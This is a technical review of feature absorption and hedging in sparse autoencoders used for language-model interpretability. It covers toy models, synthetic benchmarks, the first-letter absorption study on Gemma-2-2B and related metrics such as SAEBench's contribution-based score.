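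Tying also prevents the encoder from avoiding interference. If two features have a cosine of 0.1, a tied latent for one of them gets a score of 0.1 from the other. An untied encoder can tilt away until that score is zero. The team saw this drawback when they put ten features into nine dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap. Absorption still occurred in the ordinary SAE. The tied SAE still recovered the true directions, but its reconstruction was no longer exact.

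Researchers sometimes accept this trade. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, ties the weights so that each feature corresponds to a single direction, noting that this may reduce accuracy but protects against absorption. However, *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed absorption or something similar. The success in the toy model is best read as confirming how absorption works, since preventing the asymmetry removes the effect. It isn't good evidence that tying would fix an SAE trained on a language model.

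### What the small models leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe the synthetic experiments common in SAE research as too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. The criticism covers some of Chanin's own earlier work. It is a fair criticism of experiments meant to compare SAE designs, but a little harsh on the four-feature experiment, which needed only to show that a hierarchy can cause absorption when everything else is easy.

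The experiment can't show how much absorption to expect in practice. Its four features fit into 50 dimensions without overlap, whereas a language model probably has far more features than dimensions. The version with ten features in nine dimensions shows that absorption can occur despite some interference, but a real SAE must represent thousands of features, many related at several levels.

The toy SAE also has exactly one latent for each of its four features, so a clean solution exists, but the SAE does not end up with it. An SAE trained on a language model almost certainly has too few latents. It has to leave some features out, so its errors have no single obvious cause. *Broken Latents* reports that even tied SAEs learn mixed latents when latents are too few.

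Finally, the toy model has one parent and one child, and the child takes over every input the parent misses. Zhang and colleagues found absorption to be much more scattered in Gemma-2-2B, where each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that a first-letter latent missed. None of those absorbing latents was a strict child of the first-letter latent. Of the small models, the one in the 95% experiment comes closest to this, but its child still appears without the parent far less often than many of the absorbing latents in Gemma-2-2B do.

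## Larger and narrower synthetic tests: hedging and features that are never recovered

When an SAE is too narrow to give "dog" its own latent, the "animal" latent still fires on dogs but mixes in part of the "dog" direction. Chanin and colleagues studied this effect, called feature hedging, first in SAEs with a single latent and then in language models.

### Hedging with one latent

In the running example, 20% of inputs are f₁ (an animal other than a dog) and 5% are f₁ + f₂ (a dog). Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases, and reads and writes along the same direction of length 1:

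l = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

At θ = 0 the latent represents "animal" exactly. For an input a, the latent's activation is l·a and the output is (l·a)l, so the squared error is ‖a‖² − (l·a)². This equals sin²θ for other animals and 1 − sin 2θ for dogs. The expected error is therefore

p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

For small θ, the first term grows with θ², while the second shrinks by about 2p₁₁θ, so a little mixing always lowers the error. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀, which is 0.5 here. At that point, θ is about 13° and the latent has 0.24 parts "dog" to one part "animal". The expected error falls from 0.050 to 0.038.

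Chanin and colleagues trained an ordinary single-latent SAE on data with these frequencies. The child's component was about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder, which is close to the calculated value. They also varied how the two features depend on each other:

| Relation | f₂ present when f₁ is | f₂ present when f₁ is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ only |
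| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂ with a weak L1 penalty, f₁ only with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

A stronger L1 penalty helps only with the positive correlation, because f₂ sometimes appears alone there, and a latent that includes some f₂ then fires when it shouldn't, which adds to the penalty. A child never appears without its parent, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire on more inputs, and neither does adding a negative component.

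Even when the features were independent, the decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every output, learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contain f₂. The bias acts like a latent that is always on, so every feature is in effect its child.

Hedging and absorption distort the parent's encoder in opposite directions:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
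| Child's own latent | Missing | Present |
| Parent's encoder | Gains some of the child | Gains a negative amount of the child |
| Parent's decoder | Gains some of the child | Stays correct |
| Child's decoder | Does not exist | Gains the parent |
| In a wider SAE | Less severe | More severe |

Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. The two effects have opposite signs in the encoder, which suggests that they could cancel. Some Matryoshka SAEs use this idea.

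A hedged "animal" latent still detects dogs well. In the example, it fires at 1.20 on dogs and 0.97 on other animals. Hedging does harm when a latent mixes in small positive and negative amounts of many correlated features. It then responds slightly to all of them, and steering with it pushes the model in all those directions at once.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows which features a language-model SAE is missing, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both on another 250 million. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. Their measure, the hedging degree, is the average length of the difference between the two SAEs' old decoder columns along the 64 new columns, minus its length along 64 random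 ones.

In SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, but it was still above zero in the widest SAE. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 affected hedging much less than changing the width did. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, possibly because an L1 penalty discourages mixing in positively correlated features.

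The trend with width fits the theory, but a hedging degree above zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Unlike random latents, trained latents tend to point in directions along which activations vary a lot. The score would therefore also rise if the old columns shifted within those directions for a reason other than hedging.

In one case study, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files but also for other kinds of link. Before CSS had its own latent, the "rel" latent had apparently included some of the CSS direction.

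### A wrongly chosen L0

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still be unable to activate enough latents at once. In artificial data, the average number of features present per input is known. *Sparse but Wrong* calls this number the true L0. The first experiment used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four.

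A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away from that solution. Its latents for four of the features each mixed in some of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, the latents mixed in a negative amount of the fifth feature instead, and without correlation they did not mix features.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, although many stayed correct. The researchers then built an SAE with exactly the right directions and limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with distorted latents, so choosing between them by reconstruction at the same L0 would favor the distorted one.

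The paper proves a version of this for two features and a tied SAE that can use only one latent per input. Its numerical example uses a nested pair in which the parent appears alone on 40% of inputs and with the child on another 40%. The correct latents give an expected error of 0.4, because the SAE always misses one feature when both are present. Changing the parent's latent to a mixture of 0.6 parent and 0.4 child lowers the error to 0.154.

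Full absorption lowers the error even further in this example, to zero, if one latent points along the parent and the other along the joint direction, (f₁ + f₂)/√2. When both features are present, the joint latent scores √2 and the parent's scores 1, so only the joint latent activates. The proof excludes this solution because it fixes the second latent on the child. The solution also works with tied weights, which prevented absorption in the four-feature L1 experiment. Here the parent's encoder needs no negative component, because the limit on active latents keeps the parent's latent off.

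A second theorem shows that, for any number of features, the correct solution is not even a local minimum if some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use. Its formula favours positive mixing whatever the correlation, but the trained SAEs mixed features negatively when the correlation was negative and not at all when it was zero. The difference may arise because the theorem assumes an SAE without biases. As in the single-latent experiment, a bias can supply a feature's average strength, leaving only the correlation for the latents to use.

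Choosing the right L0 may not cure absorption. A higher L0 removes one cause, the shortage of slots, but these data sets contain correlated features and no strict hierarchies, so they do not show that an SAE at the true L0 would keep a parent and child separate. In the two-feature case, any L1 penalty favors absorption, and the training loss of a BatchTopK SAE with enough slots does not discourage it.

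The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For an SAE with 25 latents trained on data with 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present per input, though the latents still hedged. The L0 at the start of training matters too. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

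The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns as a guide. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers near that value. Most public SAEs with a known L0 have one below 100, so some of the absorption found in them may come from an L0 that is too low.

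There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, worked better at a high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did.

### An experiment with neither recovery nor merging

The SAEs in the small experiments found all or most of the features but distorted some. Plascencia's SAEs found almost none. His experiment follows a protocol from Levine's research agenda that was meant to map when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges nested pairs.

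The data contain 256 features, grouped into 128 pairs, with random directions in 64 dimensions. A chosen share of the pairs are nested, so the child can appear only with its parent. Each unnested feature appears on one input in 32, which gives eight features per input on average when no pairs are nested. Feature strengths vary between 1 and 2. The SAEs use ReLU and a plain L1 penalty. In each of ten settings, Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different starting weights. Each SAE received 200,000 updates, and every update used the whole training set.

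An SAE counted as fully recovering the features if each feature had its own decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A column counted as a merge if it was close to a combination of two features but not too close to either one. None of the 200 SAEs achieved full recovery or contained a merge. Only 0.42% of the possible feature matches reached the cosine threshold, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones.

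Here are the results for SAEs with 256 latents and the strongest penalty. The second column gives the median, across features, of the cosine between each feature and its nearest decoder column.

| Share of pairs nested | Median best cosine | Code density relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 15 times |
| 20% | 0.59 | 17 times |
| 50% | 0.58 | 20 times |
| 80% | 0.54 | 24 times |
| 100% | 0.47 | 28 times |

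Nesting made little difference to the cosines until most pairs were nested. The density ratio rose mainly because nested data contain fewer active features. The SAEs learned something, since 256 random columns would give a median of about 0.34.

Longer training did not help. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the setting with the highest median cosine, the median rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training, which computes each update from a small random sample, reached a similar plateau about 64 times faster. He used it to train another 3,300 SAEs over the full range of nesting, penalty and width, and again found no full recoveries and no merges. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features. In the best settings, about 4.6% of features had a match when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were.

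### Does this contradict the account of absorption?

Nesting had almost no effect here, although the simple account predicts that it leads a sparse autoencoder to absorb parent features. But these SAEs were hardly sparse. Even in the setting with the fewest active latents, about 75 fired per input, more than the 64 numbers in each activation. With that many columns in use, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs without any column matching a feature. The effective number of active latents may be lower, because the count includes extremely weak activations.

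Strict thresholds are not the main reason for the null result. In every setting, lowering the recovery threshold to 0.90 would still leave at least 220 of the 256 features without a match in an average SAE. The current thresholds do leave some cases unclassified. For perpendicular features, a child's column that contains between 0.33 and 0.48 of its parent counts as neither recovered nor merged.

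Crowding is a better explanation. If an encoder reads along the true directions, eight active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.54 to the score of an absent one. A threshold low enough to detect a feature at strength 1 would then let through about 3% of the absent features, or roughly eight more. This interference would double the number of active latents, so it can explain only part of a tenfold excess.

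The plain L1 design probably matters as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even more crowded test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost no features, but a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. When frequencies varied, all the designs found only the most common features. An SAE can therefore recover features despite crowding, but replacing the L1 penalty with a newer method doesn't guarantee that it will.

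Plascencia also points out that nesting made the child features rarer. A nested child appears on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32, so any effect of nesting is mixed with the effect of rarity. The incentive to absorb such a child is also small, because the saving in the two-feature proof is proportional to how often the child appears. Children in the four-feature experiment were about 50 times as common as these nested ones.

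Hierarchy does affect trained SAEs in easier conditions. Zhang trained TopK SAEs on synthetic families, varying sparsity, the correlation between siblings and the number of children (up to 64). The formula for parent-only coding predicted where a single parent latent would replace the children's latents.

Plascencia's result is therefore weak evidence against the mechanism of absorption, because that mechanism concerns SAEs whose latents already roughly match features. It is much stronger evidence against assuming that training reaches the best dictionary, because Levine's two-feature optimum merges the pair and none of the 3,500 trained SAEs contained a merge.

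### A larger benchmark with hierarchies

*SynthSAEBench*, from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is much larger and less crowded. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present per input. Its 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Siblings never appear together, and a child tends to be stronger when its parent is. The benchmark raises the sampling rate of children to offset the effect of nesting, which largely avoids the confusion between nesting and rarity in Plascencia's data.

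The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign, is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives roughly 0.37 for Plascencia's data, so if their estimate is reasonable, his features overlap much more than a language model's would.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately too few for all the features. Each latent's score was its F1 as a detector of the feature its decoder column matched best. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain the information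 in linear form, but the SAEs fail to extract all of it.

The benchmark doesn't show how much of this gap comes from absorption. With four features for every latent, hedging is bound to contribute, and the F1 score does not separate the two. Every reported version of the data also includes trees, so there are no reported results for the same features without a hierarchy. The closest comparison is a version with deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The ranking stayed much the same. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between, and the plain L1 SAE did poorly on every measure.

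Reconstruction was again a bad guide to whether the latents were right. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed activations best but matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs reconstructed even more of the variance, but their latents became worse. They had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the best latents.

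SAEs of this width can score higher than 0.88. In the blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers describes leaving Anthropic's Claude to improve the design overnight, which raised F1 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, F1 reached 0.97, matching the probes. Part of the gain came from combining the Matryoshka design with an encoder based on a 2010 dictionary-learning algorithm. The developer suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and planned to test the method on versions with different correlations and feature frequencies.

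## Absorption measured in real language models: the first-letter study

Researchers can't compare an SAE's whole dictionary with the true features of a real language model, as they do in synthetic tests, but they can test it on a single concept for which they have correct labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token as that concept and found latents with the same kind of exceptions as in their toy SAEs.

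### Why the first letter

A few lines of code can label the first letter of every token in a model's vocabulary. The model has no direct access to the letters, because it receives each token as a number identifying a vocabulary entry. If it can name the first letter of "short", it must have learned this from its training text, and its activations must contain the information in some form. Researchers can also prompt the model to name the letter and then check which parts of an activation the answer depends on. The hierarchy is also strict, because the token "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S", and each letter has many children of this kind.

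Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new word. One prompt begins with "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The researchers took the activation at the token "dog", not at the end of the prompt, and used it both for the linear probes and as the input to the SAEs. They restricted the test to tokens of English letters, with or without a leading space.

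The main model was the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which names first letters accurately for tokens of any length. It spells whole tokens less accurately as they get longer, so the first letter is the safer test. If the model often gave wrong answers, a latent might fail to activate only because the model didn't know the answer. The SAEs were the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover every layer and a wide range of L0 values.

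### Latents compared with probes

The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. To find the SAE's own detector for each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out clearly from the thousands of others. Choosing the latent that worked best as a one-latent classifier gave nearly identical results, so the selection method probably doesn't explain the latents' weak performance.

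No SAE matched the probes on F1, and the type of error depended on L0. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents seldom fired on tokens that start with the wrong letter but missed many that start with the right one (high precision, low recall). In SAEs with a high L0, they fired on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones.

Absorption can explain the low recall at low L0, but not the low precision at high L0, where the latents fire too often. *Sparse but Wrong* found that SAEs mixed features when L0 was too high, which is one possible cause of the low precision.

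The best L0 also varied by letter, which an average over the alphabet doesn't show. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest in the SAEs with the lowest L0, while for other letters it peaked at an L0 of about 30 to 50.

The first-letter latents affect the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on tokens that begin with that letter. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter. The edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. But these results are averages, and the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because if a "short" latent is supplying the letter S, switching off the "starts with S"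 latent has no effect.

### The case of "short"

The example used so far comes from a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71, for example, would give about this score. In a sample prompt with several words that begin with S, the latent fired on all of them except "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

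Another latent, number 1085, fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and its top examples don't suggest any connection to spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects. When decoder columns have length 1, a latent's contribution to the output along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine. The stronger activation makes up for the smaller cosine, so "short" receives about as much "starts with S" as the other words do.

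A cosine of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.71 that full absorption produces when parent and child have equal strength. If the probe points along the parent's direction and the rest of the "short" decoder is perpendicular to it, the word's own part is about 8.3 times as strong as the letter's part. With this imbalance, absorption would reduce an L1 penalty by more than it does at equal strengths. If the letter's strength is 1, the activations of separate latents would add up to 9.27, while a single combined latent would need an activation of 8.33. The reduction of 0.94 is almost the letter latent's entire activation, compared with a reduction of 0.59 when the strengths are equal. The imbalance also makes absorption hard to spot in the decoder, because the letter is a small part of it.

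### Is the probe only recognising the word?

A sceptic could argue that the probe memorised which tokens begin with S instead of finding a "starts with S" direction. Its success on "short" would then show only that the activation identifies the word, and it would be correct for the SAE to represent "short" with a single "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues tested what the model uses by ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the output changes. Their measure was

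m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the other 25 letters)

and a latent's ablation effect is the amount by which m falls when the latent is set to zero. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so the researchers added the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. With every latent left in place, the model's answer is then the same as it would be without the SAE, and any change after an ablation comes from the missing latent.

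When the word was "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. This result alone doesn't establish absorption, because the ablation also removes the information that the word is "short". Without that information, we can't expect the model to spell the word, whether or not it represents the first letter separately.

The second experiment separates the two. The researchers first projected the probe direction out of the latent's decoder, then ablated what was left.

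| Ablated part of latent 1085 | Letter component | Rest of the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole latent | Removed | Removed | Much larger than for any other latent |
| Latent without the probe direction | Kept | Removed | No longer significant |

Because the cosine is 0.12, the probe direction makes up only about 1.4% of the decoder column's squared length. The second ablation therefore removes nearly everything that latent 1085 adds for "short", and the model still gives the right letter. If the letter had come from that latent's information about the word, the second ablation should have harmed the answer almost as much as the first did.

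This test doesn't rule out one version of the objection, in which the probe learned a sum of separate word directions, as in the earlier example of dogs, cats and horses. If the model's later layers also used that sum to find the letter, the second ablation would leave the component along it intact. The probes' success on held-out tokens is better evidence against this possibility, though it is weaker if close variants, such as "short" with and without a leading space, were divided between the training and held-out sets. Still, the two tests together make it likely that the model has a real first-letter direction and that latent 6510 misses it on "short".

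### How the absorption rate works

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a procedure they could run on every letter and SAE.

1. Find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only k latents. Start with one latent and add another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens on which all of these latents are at zero, although the ordinary linear probe identifies the letter correctly. If a letter has more than 200 such tokens, take a random sample of 200.
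3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these tokens.
4. Count a token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens beginning with S and the main latents miss 300 of them. If 40 tokens in a sample of 200 misses meet the conditions in step 4, an estimated 60 of the 300 misses are absorption, and the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The other 240 misses lower the latents' recall but do not count as absorption.

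The first step keeps ordinary feature splitting out of the score. For example, in a layer-0 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the "starts with L" feature splits into a lower-case latent and a capital latent. If only the lower-case latent counted as a main latent, every capitalised L word would look like a failure. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and no later addition raised it by as much as 0.01. For the letter N, a single latent worked about as well as several. Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

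For the third step, the researchers estimated each latent's effect using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. This is much faster than rerunning the model once for every latent, but it only approximates a real ablation.

### Are the thresholds reasonable?

The researchers set all three thresholds by inspecting examples, and chose values near the middle of the ranges they thought would work. For the F1 increase, the range was 0.01 to 0.05. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later study of an SAE design, keeps the threshold of 0.03 but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. This addition is sensible because if an SAE has no good latent for a letter, the latents for individual words must represent the letter, and it would be misleading to say that they had taken it over from a general latent.

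The cosine threshold of 0.025 is weak on its own. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025. The researchers describe the threshold mainly as a filter that takes little compute. Most of the absorbing latents they found had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15.

The required lead of 1.0 in ablation effect largely determines which cases count as absorption. A change of 1.0 in m multiplies the odds of the correct letter against a typical wrong one by about 2.7. In a typical clear case, the absorbing latent had an effect above 6, a factor of more than 400, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The researchers therefore expected any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 to work about equally well. That seems right for clear cases, but the threshold could matter much more when two latents share the effect.

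They also tried using the highest logit among the wrong letters instead of the average. Across layers 0 to 3, absorption varied with L0 in almost the same way, and the average gave slightly lower rates.

### Results on Gemma

Absorption was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 and in those with more latents. It showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17. Rates varied widely between letters, and a letter with a high rate in one SAE did not always have a high rate in another.

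In an independent replication, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, and averaged 3.2% over the SAEs tested. Dvořák does not specify which version of the score produced these figures. The later benchmark version, which doesn't rely on ablation, gives 8% for one SAE from the same layer with an L0 of 80, according to Neuronpedia's evaluation page for that SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*.

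Both trends agree with the theory. A lower L0 increases the benefit of absorption, and a wider SAE has more latents for single words, which can absorb the first-letter feature. Widening an SAE usually improves its reconstruction but can also make its general latents less reliable.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers the precision of the first-letter latents, and making the SAE narrower increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning the SAE's size and sparsity can reduce absorption somewhat but can't remove it.

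Dvořák's rates are averages over all tokens that start with a given letter, so even the highest may look small. But the failures are not random. The main latent may fail almost every time on a token such as "short", so repeating the measurement on the same word doesn't help.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

All Gemma Scope SAEs come from one developer and use the JumpReLU design. JumpReLU's learned firing thresholds might contribute to the result by completely silencing a main latent that absorption has only weakened.

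Chanin and colleagues therefore trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B from Alibaba and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta. They used the standard L1 design for both models and also trained TopK SAEs on Llama. They trained each L1 SAE on 500 million tokens. The Qwen L1 SAEs had an L0 between 25 and 50 and explained 77% to 83% of the variance in the activations. The Llama L1 SAEs had an L0 between 27 and 110 and explained 74% to 89%.

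Absorption occurred in all three groups, so it is not peculiar to JumpReLU or to Google's training recipe. The TopK result also matches the toy experiment in which absorption appeared without an L1 penalty. The researchers wanted only to show that absorption occurs in each group. They tested too few of these SAEs to show which design absorbs most, and the SAEs differ in sparsity and reconstruction as well as in design.

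### Cases the rate can't detect

The procedure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In early layers, the information about a word's first letter sits at the word's own position. Around layer 18, the model's attention, which moves information between positions, copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, changing the activation at the word's position has little effect on the answer, so every latent there has an ablation effect near zero. The researchers believe absorption continues in these layers, but they can't confirm it with this method.

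The rate also misses some absorption in the layers it does cover. A token doesn't count if two latents each supply half of the letter information, because neither has a clear lead. It also doesn't count if a main latent fires even weakly, which excludes the partial absorption seen in toy models. Chanin and colleagues regard the rate as a conservative estimate for these reasons. They describe possible changes, such as measuring how much of the probe direction each latent supplies instead of ablating the latent, and allowing the main latents to fire weakly. They preferred the strict version because they wanted to establish that absorption exists and affects the model's behaviour.

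Another problem is that ablation effects depend on the model as well as the SAE. Dvořák varied the number and quality of the solved examples in the prompts, which made the model's first-letter accuracy range from 53% to 97%. The ablation-based rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% over this range. A low rate could therefore mean that the SAE has little absorption or that the model is bad at the task, so comparisons between models need to account for accuracy.

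### How far does a spelling test generalise?

Spelling may be an unusually favourable case for absorption. The children are single tokens that recur in exactly the same form, and an SAE easily learns a latent for a frequent token. For "short", the letter component is also small compared with the word component, so an L1 penalty especially favours absorbing it. The children of a concept such as deception are spread over many phrasings and situations, so an SAE may be less likely to learn a latent for each one. The theory predicts absorption wherever a common parent accompanies rarer children that have latents, but the first-letter study tests this prediction only for spelling.

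The prompts also differ from the ordinary text the SAEs were trained on. The model has already read several examples about first letters when it reaches the word being tested, so the activation may contain more spelling information than usual, and the SAEs' latents might respond differently. This matters less in the early layers, where an activation depends mostly on the token itself.

Dvořák applied the test to other properties. For the last letter of a token, absorption again rose as L0 fell, and its rate was similar to that for first letters. For capitalisation, however, the ablation-based procedure found no absorption in any of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B, or in any of 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Neither poor model performance nor a faulty procedure explains this absence, because the larger model identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy and the same procedure detected first-letter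 absorption at the same layer.

This is an exception to the idea that every common parent will lose some of its children to single latents, although it comes from one property and one family of models. It doesn't show that the latents for capitalisation are reliable. Dvořák suggests that the SAE may spread the concept over several latents, in which case no single latent would have the lead that step 4 requires. A measure based on how much each latent contributes to the probe direction did flag 12% of candidates on this property, compared with 3% for a random direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses such a measure to extend the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Such measures can cover concepts that a model doesn't readily name when prompted, but they don't provide direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing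 latent.

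## How widespread absorption is and what it costs: benchmarks and practical tasks

Karvonen and colleagues added a contribution-based absorption metric to SAEBench because the original absorption rate can't measure absorption that occurs in late layers, is partial or is shared among several latents. In some SAEs, most of the absorption they found was partial, shared or both.

### A score based on the probe direction

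Let a be the model's activation for a token, and let p be the direction of the first-letter probe, scaled to length 1. The dot product a · p is the amount of the letter's direction in the activation. A latent with activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, also of length 1, contributes cᵢ = zᵢ(dᵢ · p) to that amount. Karvonen and colleagues choose each letter's main latents with k-sparse probes, as in the original study. A token then counts as absorption if it meets three conditions:

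1. The probe identifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains: Σ_main cᵢ < a · p.
3. Other latents supply at least a minimum share τ of it: Σ_other cᵢ / (a · p) ≥ τ.

The "other" sum includes only latents with a positive contribution and a cosine with the probe above some cut-off, up to a maximum number of latents. The token's score is the share of the SAE's letter information that comes from these latents:

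score = Σ_other cᵢ / (Σ_other cᵢ + Σ_main cᵢ)

A token that fails a condition scores 0. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench's charts plot 1 minus this average, so higher values are better.

Suppose that a · p is 10 for the token "short", the minimum share is 0.4 and the cosine cut-off is 0.1. These latents fire:

| Latent | Activation | Cosine with probe | Contribution |
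|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (main) | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| "short" | 50 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| "brief" | 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| newspaper text | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The main latent supplies 2.4 of the 10 units, which meets the second condition. The latents for "short" and "brief" supply 6.8, or 0.68 of the total, which meets the third. The newspaper latent is below the cut-off and doesn't count. The score is 6.8/(6.8 + 2.4) = 0.74. The original rate would not have counted this as absorption, because the main latent fires.

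### Designs, widths and layers

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Plain ReLU SAEs absorbed the most and Matryoshka SAEs the least, at least for L0 values between 40 and 200. Good reconstruction did not guarantee low absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the model's predictions better but absorbed more than SAEs whose penalty gradually changes from L1 towards L0 during training.

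Raising L0 reduced absorption. Widening the SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased it in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs showed the same trend from 16,000 to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Over the same range, reconstruction improved, as did automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. Someone who relied on these two measures would therefore choose the wider SAE and get less reliable general latents. The theory can explain why absorption and interpretability scores both rise, because a new latent for a single word is easy to describe and can also absorb the feature for the word's first letter.

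The score can also be used in layers where the ablation method could not. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, applied it to every layer of Gemma-2-2B and found average absorption of 6.7% in both layers 0 to 8 and layers 9 to 17, and 12.1% in layers 18 to 25. These figures support Chanin and colleagues' suspicion that absorption continues in late layers. By then, however, the model has already copied the letter elsewhere, so a latent's failure to fire is little evidence of how the model arrives at its answer, though it would still mislead someone who uses the latent as a detector.

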